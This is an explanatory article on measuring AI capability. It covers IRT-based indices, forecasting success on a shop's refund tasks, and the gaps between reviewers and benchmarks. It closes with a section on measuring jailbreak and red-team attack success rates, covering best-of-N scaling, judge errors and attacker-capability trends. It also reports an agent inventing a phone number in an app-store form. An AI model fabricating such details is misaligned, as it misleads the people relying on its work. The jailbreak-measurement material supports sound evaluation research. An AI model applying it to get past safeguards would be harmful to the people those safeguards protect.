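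A more direct approach would be to add groups of people to the ECI's table as extra test takers. But the ECI's formula, with positive slopes, gives the more capable test taker a higher expected score on every benchmark. If most people beat a model on abstract puzzles while the model beats them on graduate-level science questions, the formula can't reproduce both results, wherever it places the people and the model on its single scale.

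### Which estimates survive small samples

Even when a single scale is appropriate, the software may not recover it. Jiang and colleagues tested this with simulated data whose true values they knew. They took item properties and capability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, generated results under three IRT models, and varied the set-up to produce 18,000 conditions.

One study compared four estimation tools. Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of values. Variational inference replaces the exact Bayesian answer with a simpler approximation. The fourth trains a neural network to produce the estimates. The classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. The tools that could handle them could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models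 or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed.

AI data often have both problems. The ECI avoids the worst of the computing problem by estimating two main properties for each of a few dozen benchmarks, rather than for each of thousands of items. Epoch AI can therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo. It accepts a fit only if it meets set standards, including close agreement between four separate runs of the sampler. Such agreement shows that the sampler has converged, but not that the formula suits the data.

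*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* takes one model from each interval of a ranking and a few extra from the top and bottom. This selection also helps, because it avoids filling the sample with near-copies from the middle of the ranking.

### The same items in other languages

A translated question requires the same knowledge as the original, so translation is a relatively mild test of whether item properties carry over to new conditions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) evaluated about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. They fitted IRT models separately for each language.

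Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, is 1 if the items fall in the same order in every language and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the mathematics problems, W was 0.54 for difficulty under the Rasch model. It was only about 0.18 for discrimination, and 0.41 for the guessing parameter. Within each language, estimates from two halves of the models agreed well, so noise alone doesn't explain the differences between languages.

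The difficulty ranks of individual problems varied widely between languages, with a typical standard deviation of 48 places out of 250, compared with about 70 if the order had been random. For discrimination ranks, the standard deviation was 67, which is almost random. Difficulty ranks correlated at 0.67 between English and Spanish, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. In MMLU, questions on science and medicine kept their order better than questions on business, the humanities and other subjects.

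Dhar and colleagues then looked for differential item functioning. They used the quarter of items with the most stable ranks as anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, and tested whether the remaining items had become easier or harder. The instability came from particular items rather than from a general effect of language, so a benchmark's maintainers could remove the faulty translations and keep the rest of the benchmark.

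Model rankings were much more stable than the item properties. The researchers kept the most informative half of the items and compared model rankings on that half with rankings on the full test. When they selected MMLU items by difficulty alone, the median correlation was 1.00 for models not used in the selection. When they also used discrimination and guessing, it was 0.69. For a shop that serves customers in several languages, the ranking of candidate models may carry over well even if forecasts for particular kinds of request do not.

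### One ability or several

Under the single-scale formula, two models with the same capability should score about the same on every benchmark. In a 2025 Epoch AI data set, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all had ECI values between 138.57 and 138.59, but they scored 40%, 64% and 73% respectively on OTIS Mock AIME, a test of competition mathematics. Their ECI values were based partly on their results on this test, so the gap between expected and actual scores could be even larger for a model without such results.

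Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different skills.

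In safety testing, a single score would be more misleading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three underlying abilities in eight safety benchmarks. Models that scored higher on benchmarks of refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on benchmarks that penalise refusing harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would do very well on the first kind and very badly on the second, so its average score would be mediocre and reflect neither result.

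*Messier* (2026) compares results for up to 169 models on up to 28 AI agent benchmarks, which cover tasks such as programming, office work and using graphical interfaces. If all the benchmarks ranked models in nearly the same order, a single component would account for most of the variation in results. The analysis found a common component, but also substantial variation specific to each benchmark.

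*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), by contrast, finds strong correlations between the abilities that different pre-training benchmarks measure in the same models. These results need not conflict. When models differ greatly in size, the better ones usually do better on everything, which produces high correlations. Among a handful of leading models, such as this year's best models that the shop is comparing, general capability varies less and specialisation matters more.

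*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks, uses two Rasch models to test whether a pair of benchmarks measures the same ability. One model gives each AI system a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gives it a separate ability for each. The two-ability model will always fit the existing data at least as well because it has more values to adjust. An evaluator should therefore hide some of the answers, fit both models to the rest, and see which one predicts the hidden answers better.

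If two abilities explain benchmark scores better than one, the simplest response is to build a separate scale for each. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* does this for computer security by combining about fifteen benchmarks into a separate index. Most of them test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, so the index measures this skill more than the ability to find flaws.

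### Whether the intervals mean anything

Because trends in the ECI look like measurements of speed, it is tempting to say that a rise from 140 to 150 is the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 160. The objection is that the equality comes from the choice of the logistic curve. In the Rasch model, with x = exp(θ) and d = exp(b), the chance of success becomes

P = x / (x + d)

This gives exactly the same probabilities as before, so data cannot determine whether θ or x is the better scale. But models with θ values of 1, 2 and 3 have x values of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The two steps are equal in θ, but the second is 2.7 times as large as the first in x, so steady progress in θ is accelerating progress in x.

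For example, Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizon was roughly proportional to exp(3.69 × C), where C is capability on their original scale. Capability had been rising linearly by about 0.55 units a year, which implies that the time horizon was multiplying by about 7.6 each year. The two measures rank models in nearly the same order, but only the time horizon shows progress accelerating.

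*Position* (2025) makes a related criticism, that ability in IRT is defined by the chosen statistical model. Under the two-parameter model, two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail on items with different discriminations. Someone who reads ability as a success rate will misinterpret the difference.

For many decisions, however, the size of the intervals doesn't matter. Choosing the better of two models requires only their order, which is the same for θ and x. Predicting a score doesn't depend on interval size either, because the evaluator converts known scores into a capability and then converts that capability back into an expected score. The second conversion undoes any stretching of the scale in the first.

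Claims about acceleration, including Anthropic's slope ratio, depend on the scale's intervals. A sudden bend is better evidence than a gradual one, because smoothly stretching a scale changes the slopes just before and just after a given point by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio can change a great deal when the slopes are measured over segments that cover a wide range of capability. Anyone who reports an acceleration should check whether it also appears on another reasonable scale, such as time horizon.

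### Checks before using a common scale

To test a common scale on held-out models, the evaluator sets aside some model families and estimates the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the others. The evaluator then places each held-out model on the scale using half of its benchmarks and predicts its scores on the other half. About 90% of the actual scores should fall within the 90% prediction intervals, and the predictions should be more accurate than a simple guess, such as the average score on each benchmark.

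Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75% by itself, and the median for 18 single benchmarks was 62%. A random split like this mixes old and new models, so holding out the latest releases is a harder test and closer to the evaluator's real task.

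An evaluator can test the scale by fitting it separately to each developer's models. If the scale holds, the fits should give roughly the same benchmark difficulties after conversion to a common zero and unit. To judge whether a discrepancy matters, the evaluator can convert it to a difference in score. Near 50%, each ECI point changes the expected score by a quarter of the benchmark's slope, so a six-point disagreement about difficulty changes the forecast by about 12 percentage points on WeirdML and about 30 on ARC-AGI. The evaluator should also compare fits to older and newer models, because leaked questions could affect the two groups differently.

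When only a few models or benchmarks connect two parts of the data, as in Anthropic's index, the evaluator should leave out each one in turn and repeat the fit. If leaving one out shifts a model's estimated score by more than is acceptable for the decision, the two parts need more shared results to link them. When two models are close, the evaluator should calculate the difference between them in every refit. Their separate intervals may overlap even if one model is ahead in nearly every refit, because changing the set of benchmarks often moves both scores in the same direction.

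Ho and colleagues suspect that their estimates for the newest benchmarks were too high, because most models still scored close to zero on them. A model that has nearly saturated every benchmark could also be slightly or much stronger than the scale suggests. Under the logistic model, the information a test gives about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the expected score. If two benchmarks have the same slope and a model scores 98% on one and 50% on the other, the first gives only about a thirteenth as much information about the model's ability.

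Suppose the shop runs its stored refund requests on models with ECI values from 130 to 145 and estimates a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.10. The forecast for a model at 145 is 62%. If the true slope is between 0.07 and 0.13, that forecast could range from 59% to 66%, while the forecast for a new model at 160 could range from 80% to 93%. The true result could be even lower, because the formula assumes that a capable enough model reaches 100%. If the reviewers' answers are wrong for one request in ten, even a perfect model will score about 90%. The shop should therefore give forecasts only up to about 145 and run any stronger model on the stored requests.

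## Predicting success on ordinary work

After placing a model on a scale, the online shop still has to convert that position into the percentage of refund requests the model will handle properly. The benchmark score predicts this percentage poorly if the shop's requests are harder than the benchmark's tasks or its reviewers are stricter than the benchmark's scoring rule. Even a correct decision may save the shop less work than expected. The shop needs a separate adjustment for each of these problems.

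### Averaging over the mix of tasks

To forecast a success rate over many tasks, the evaluator uses the logistic formula to calculate the chance of success at each difficulty and averages the results, weighting each by how common the difficulty is:

expected success rate = Σ_k w_k × 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here w_k is the share of tasks with difficulty b_k. Suppose a model has ability 1, every task has discrimination 1, and refund requests come in three kinds. Simple requests, such as returning an unopened item on time, have difficulty 0. Requests that require some judgement about the policy have difficulty 2, and those with conflicting order records have difficulty 4.

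| Kind of request | Difficulty | Chance of success | Share of benchmark | Share of live requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0 | 73% | 80% | 50% |
| Needs judgement | 2 | 27% | 15% | 30% |
| Conflicting records | 4 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| **Expected success rate** | | | **63%** | **46%** |

The forecast for live requests is 17 points lower, although the model is the same.

Putting the live requests' average difficulty of 1.4 into the formula would give a 40% chance of success instead of the correct 46%, because the curve is not a straight line. The gap between benchmark and live success rates also changes with ability. A model with ability 3 would succeed on 89% of the benchmark and 75% of live requests, and one with ability 5 on 97% and 93%. An evaluator who subtracted the weakest model's 17-point gap from these two models' benchmark scores would underestimate how often both succeed on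 live requests.

The forecast needs a margin of error. If the ability estimate could be off by 0.5 in either direction, the success rate on live requests could be anywhere from 37% to 54%.

The formula must also use the ability of the configuration that will serve customers, which may be untested. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimate this by adding the language model's ability to the scaffold's. They tested the method on held-out combinations of model and scaffold, using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified the AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a forecast based only on how often other agents had solved each task. The method requires data on both the model and the scaffold in other combinations. Ge and colleagues caution that simple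 addition may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

### Estimating how hard the deployment tasks are

The most direct way to find the difficulty of stored requests is to run reference models of known ability on a random sample of them. This can be expensive for agents. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for an average run on SWE-bench Verified, so they tried to predict the difficulty of coding tasks that no agent had attempted.

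They first fitted the Rasch model to existing results, then used a form of linear regression to predict each task's difficulty from its features. These features included numerical summaries of the task's text and a language model's ratings of, for instance, how much specialist knowledge the task required. For new tasks from a familiar benchmark, forecasts using the combined features had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.84 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for forecasts based only on each agent's average success rate.

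Predictions were less accurate for a benchmark that the researchers had left out entirely. Predictions from the language model's ratings had an AUC of 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and 0.74 on GSO, which tests whether agents can make programs run faster. Fitting the actual results gave 0.91 on both. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate. A company's own work is probably more like the left-out benchmark than like new tasks from a familiar one.

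The AUC also measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. If every predicted difficulty were one unit too low, the AUC would be the same, but the forecast for the shop would rise from 46% to 61%. The shop should therefore run reference models on at least a few dozen requests to correct the overall level, even if it predicts the difficulty of the rest.

How long people take on a task is another clue to its difficulty. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) compared IRT difficulties with human completion times on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. Difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of completion time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times the completion time. If the refund requests followed the same pattern and a simple one, with difficulty 0, took a member of staff 4 minutes, a request of difficulty 2 would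 take about 20 minutes and one of difficulty 4 about 1 hour 45 minutes. The shop could use its staff's logged times to estimate difficulties roughly.

The shop would have to adjust for its staff's knowledge of its systems and policy, because METR's times are for people who have relevant expertise but don't know the particular task's context. If that knowledge halves the staff's times, unadjusted times will make every request look about 0.85 units easier than it is and raise the forecast from 46% to 59%. The line relating human time to difficulty may also differ between refund requests and software tasks, because a request that is tedious for a person is not necessarily hard for a model.

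The shop could also rate its requests with written rubrics, like those behind the scales based on human performance. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that comparing such ratings with a profile of a model's strengths predicted success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the models succeeded, since always predicting success would be right 88% of the time for a model that succeeds on 88% of tasks. Task mix also affects scores. In an extreme example from the same research, one model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one.

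Sometimes the evaluator can't estimate the difficulties, for instance because the service is new and has no stored requests, but can still report a range. If the shop knows only that difficulties lie between 0 and 4, the success rate of a model with ability 1 could be between 5% and 73%. If experienced staff are sure that at least half the requests will be simple, the lower limit rises to 39%.

A ranking of candidate models may still be useful when their success rates can't be predicted. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tests several ways of selecting a subset of tasks from eight agent benchmarks and finds that the subsets preserve rankings better than absolute scores. It recommends ranking agents rather than estimating their absolute capability, partly because benchmark tasks are a convenience sample of real work. Under the Rasch model, the abler of two models has the higher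 expected score on any mix of tasks. But if the models have different strengths, their ranking can reverse from one mix to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging evaluations by how well their rankings predict rankings on new tasks, but has not yet tested the idea. Anyone who needs a success rate will have to run a pilot.

### When reviewers are stricter than the test

SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as successful if the code passes automated tests. The maintainers who decide whether to merge a pull request (a proposed change to the code) also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working. In a study published in March 2026, METR measured how much the two standards differ.

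METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests and said whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models. The oldest was an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its main analysis, METR counted any pull request that failed the automated tests as rejected.

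To find out how consistent such judgements are, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which they were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's merge rate by this baseline, so a model with a merge rate of 34% received an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after allowing for the baseline, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem. When METR counted a change as successful if it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were again roughly half the automated ones.

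The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's published intervals do not include. The baseline comes from only 47 human-written changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers accept its changes on 25%, the adjusted merge rate is 37%, but it could be anywhere from 31% to 45%. That would put it between 15 and 29 points below the automated score.

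METR gives several other reasons for caution. The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not interpret the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The study covered one benchmark, one agent program and three of the benchmark's twelve projects.

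Subtracting 24 points from a newer model's score would be wrong. Even within this study, the gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 got few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due only to code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. A developer that trains its next model to follow project conventions could therefore close much of the gap without raising the automated score.

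It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Adjusted merge rates rose by 9.6 points a year less than automated scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap could be widening, stable or narrowing.

A better approach is to measure how the reviewers treat the new model's own work:

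success rate by the reviewers' standard = p × q + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of attempts that pass the automated test, q is the share of passes that reviewers accept, and r is the share of failures they accept. Suppose the shop's forecast of 46% comes from a program that checks only the refund amount, while the shop's reviewers also read the explanation to the customer. If a sample shows that the reviewers accept 70% of the decisions that pass and 4% of those that fail, the success rate is 0.46 × 0.70 + 0.54 × 0.04, or 34%.

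Evaluators often assume that r is zero. METR checked this on 31 changes that had failed the tests, spanning 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. On other benchmarks r may be much larger. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests reject working code because they require details that the instructions never mention, which makes models look worse than they are. Others check too little and pass incomplete code, which makes models look better than they are. The reviewers' sample should therefore include both passes and failures.

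### From completed tasks to useful output

The shop may care more about how much staff time the model saves than about the share of decisions it gets right. If staff can't tell which decisions are wrong, they have to check them all. Suppose a check takes a quarter as long as deciding a request from scratch and catches every error. For every 100 requests, checking takes as long as deciding 25 from scratch, and staff then redo the 66 that the model got wrong. They do the work of 91 requests, so a success rate of 34% saves only 9% of their time. If the success rate were below 25%, using the model would take more staff time than deciding every request from scratch.

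Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured a similar loss by combining public GitHub activity with records of AI use by more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because developers in the same year who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

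Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by 180% after developers adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Software releases rose by only 30%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because only the first includes autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. The results for interactive agents alone avoid this problem.

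| Stage of the work | Increase after adopting interactive agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value well below 1 means a project needs the two in nearly fixed proportions. Suppose a release takes ten days, four of them spent writing code. If AI makes the writing three times as fast, the release takes 7.3 days and the team can produce 36% more releases. Even if writing took no time, the team could produce only 67% more.

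The number of new apps in major online stores rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

The study is not a randomised experiment, and it leaves out software companies build for internal use. It measures the amount of activity rather than the share of tasks done correctly, so the ratio of 109% to 20% is not a valid way to convert a benchmark score into business results. The ratio may change as AI takes over later stages. Autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, already raised the number of pull requests by 72%, more than twice their effect on commits.

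Losses between test and use are not confined to software. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, review 28 deployment cases from education, software engineering, healthcare and law. They identify three recurring problems:

- **Proxy displacement** occurs when developers optimise a convenient measure in place of the real goal. One American health programme used patients' expected costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.
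- **Temporal collapse** means treating a short-term gain as a lasting one. Some mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms after two or three weeks, but the evidence for a benefit at longer follow-up is weak.
- **Distributional concealment** happens when an average hides poor results for some groups. In the shop's case, customers whose requests were 10% simple, 30% in need of judgement and 60% with conflicting records would have a success rate of 18%, even though the overall rate was 46%.

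Mondal and Bhardwaj chose the cases because benchmark results and usefulness had diverged, so the review can't show how often this happens. Several cases concern older systems other than language models. The review is more useful as a checklist of what to measure in a pilot.

### When benchmarks understate usefulness

People who use AI at work choose tasks they expect it to do well, so those tasks aren't a random sample. They also divide long tasks into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Anthropic examined this using conversations from November 2025, most of which involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. It estimated how long each task would take a person and used Claude to judge whether the conversation had succeeded. Together with METR's results for the same model, this gives five estimates of the task length at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time.

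| Tasks and standard of success | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, maintainers' decisions | about 8 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified, automated tests | about 50 minutes |
| METR's time-horizon tasks | about 2 hours |
| Requests through Anthropic's programming interface, mostly from businesses | about 3.5 hours |
| Conversations on Claude.ai | about 19 hours |

The longest estimate is more than 100 times the shortest. Some of this difference comes from the methods. METR describes its SWE-bench estimates as unstable, because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and Claude may be too generous when it judges conversations with Claude. But users' choice of tasks alone can have a large effect. If the shop's staff gave the model from the worked example only requests that looked easy, so that 90% were simple and 10% needed judgement, its success rate would be 68% instead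 of 46%. Both figures are correct for their own mix of requests, but only the 46% applies if the shop intends to automate every request.

Users' skill also matters. Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis with conversations from February 2026. PPC Land reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for task type, model and country. A pilot run by enthusiastic early adopters may therefore overstate how well a system will work for everyone else.

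Some benchmarks underestimate a system because a minor obstacle stops it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that could complete a task but gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The paper recommends adding open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts a long, realistic task, people help with obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, and researchers study the record of the agent's actions.

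In the first trial, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because the agent had failed at something, when it could not find login details it had already received. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

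The records also revealed problems that a pass mark alone would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for it. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues more broadly for reading such records, because a single weakness can severely limit an agent's practical use even while its benchmark scores rise. Kapoor and colleagues describe a test of office tasks in which agents could handle text tasks 40 to 100 times as long as tasks that required operating a screen.

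Open-world evaluations are poorly suited to estimating a success rate. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Results from different research groups are hard to compare, and human help can make an agent look more independent than it is. The shop could still give an agent ten complicated refund cases to handle from start to finish, let staff step in when the payment system blocks it, and record every interruption. This would show which obstacles to remove before a pilot, and the shop could then estimate the success rate from the pilot.

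## Comparing red-team attacks with attacks in deployment

Forecasts for ordinary work assume that users want the system to succeed. Some of the shop's customers will want it to fail, for example by refunding goods they have kept. Before release, a red team can imitate these customers and report an attack success rate, the share of its attempts, or of its goals, that succeeded. The shop then has to work out what that rate implies about real attackers.

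### What an attack success rate estimates

A rate of 5% could mean that one message in twenty worked, or that one goal in twenty succeeded after hundreds of messages. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, therefore treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that the evaluator must first define, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among future patients. Their main example is jailbreaking, which means getting a system to comply with requests it should refuse. The definition has four parts:

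1. The success criterion states which responses count as a success for the attacker. For the shop, it might be a promise to refund an order that the policy excludes.
2. The distribution of goals states what attackers want and how common each goal is.
3. The conditions state what attackers know, what resources they have and whether they can practise on the system itself.
4. The aggregation rule states how the results of several attempts combine into one result per goal.

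Comparing two rates is meaningful if the quantities they measure are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attack methods that lacked conceptual coherence. The first method had a success rate of 89% and the second had 31%, but the researchers generated 392 responses per goal for the first and only one for the second. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

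They also sent unmodified harmful requests to one model 50 times each. Under one sampling setting, 83% of the requests got at least one response judged a success. Other researchers had reported an 88% success rate for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of that method's apparent strength came from the number of tries.

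The number of tries allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attack methods. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one method led another by 32 percentage points on the same model. When they limited both methods to five responses per goal, which also meant changing how one of them searched, the first method trailed by 50 points.

The success rate also depends on whether an attacker uses one attack for all goals or chooses an attack for each goal. If two attacks each work on a different half of the goals, either one alone has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can pick the right one for each goal has a rate of 100%.

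### Two systems with the same failure rate

Suppose single attack attempts succeed 2% of the time against each of two systems. In the uniform system, every attack goal has a 2% chance of success per attempt. In the patchy system, a tenth of the goals have a 20% chance and the rest have none. If attempts are independent, a goal with chance p per attempt succeeds at least once in K attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

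With 50 attempts per goal, the uniform system's rate is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. The patchy system's rate is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^50), or 10%.

| Rule for counting a goal as a success | Uniform system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| The only attempt succeeds | 2% | 2% |
| At least one of 10 attempts succeeds | 18% | 9% |
| At least one of 50 attempts succeeds | 64% | 10% |
| At least one of 200 attempts succeeds | 98% | 10% |
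| Both of two attempts succeed | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The last row follows the rule in *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. This rule suits an attacker who needs a reliable method, and it makes the patchy system look ten times worse than the uniform one.

Which system is safer depends on the harm. With 100 goals and 50 attempts at each, both systems have an expected total of 100 successes. If every success costs the shop one refund, they are equally bad. If the first success at a goal does all the damage, as when an attacker obtains a secret, the uniform system is much worse. An evaluator can calculate all of these rates from the number of attempts and successes for each goal, but not from the overall rate, which is 2% for both systems.

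Those records also help to forecast what happens with more attempts than the red team can afford. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances of success across goals follow a beta distribution. For large numbers of attempts, this gives

rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after n attempts) × (n/N)^c

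They estimate c from the number of successes on each goal. A smaller c means that more goals have a near-zero chance of success, so the success rate rises more slowly with further attempts. If attacks have succeeded on 60% of goals after 100 attempts and c is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. In their experiments, forecasts of the rate at 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

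The formula always approaches 100% as N grows, because a beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success. It would eventually overestimate the success rate for the patchy system, which stays at 10% however long attackers continue. The value of c also applies only to the goals, attack method, system and judge that produced the data.

### Faulty goals and faulty judges

An attack success rate can be clearly defined and still be wrong because the test requests don't fit the definition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that another study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's policy on political activities. They found that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, was borderline for seven and was clearly allowed for two. A high success rate on these requests is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn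 against comparing rates for different kinds of harm, because nobody has checked that the requests are equally difficult.

The choice of judge can introduce a larger error. Nguyen and colleagues used two judges to score one type of attack. A program that counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that also rated how specific and convincing the responses were gave 2.7%. The researchers reviewed 50 final responses from one of the three target models and found that 31 merely restated the request. They note that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right, since judges may define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges on responses that people have labelled, which is the kind of evidence needed to settle such disagreements.

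For single attempts, the effect of judge errors follows a simple formula:

expected measured rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

The judge detects a share t of the successful attacks and wrongly counts a share f of the failed attacks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the first system, while t is 0.90 and f is 0.30 for the second. The evaluator should therefore check the judge against human decisions separately for each system and attack method. If t and f are known, the true rate is (measured rate − f)/(t − f), which gives 50% for both systems.

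Repeated attempts increase the chance of a false alarm. If every attack fails but the judge wrongly marks 1% of responses as successful attacks, and these errors are independent, attacks will appear to succeed at least once in 50 attempts for 39% of goals.

### Item response theory with attackers and defenders

The usual form of IRT has no separate parameter for the attacker. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as correct. On one benchmark of 1,000 attack dialogues, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated safety ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates depend on very few failures, since a score of 99.9% on 1,000 items means a single unsafe response. Each item's difficulty also reflects both the attacker's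 goal and the skill of whoever wrote the attack, so the estimates don't show what a better attacker would achieve.

An evaluator can separate these by giving each its own term:

log-odds of success = attacker skill + effort − system resistance − goal difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If skill is 1, effort is 0, resistance is 2 and difficulty is 1, the log-odds are −2 and the chance of success is 12%. With a skill of 2, the chance would be 27%. Resistance may need more than one value, since safety benchmarks reflect several abilities.

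The closest empirical match to this model comes from Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, who used language models as attackers in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They measured capability by the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's to get the capability gap. For most targets, the log-odds of attack success rose in a straight line with this gap. The median line was

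log-odds of success = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

If attacker and target both score 60% on MMLU-Pro, the attacker's predicted success rate is 31%. It falls to 8% if the target scores 80% instead, and rises to 71% if the attacker scores 80% and the target 60%. These are rates per goal after up to 25 attempts with the most successful of four attack methods, so they would be too high for single attempts.

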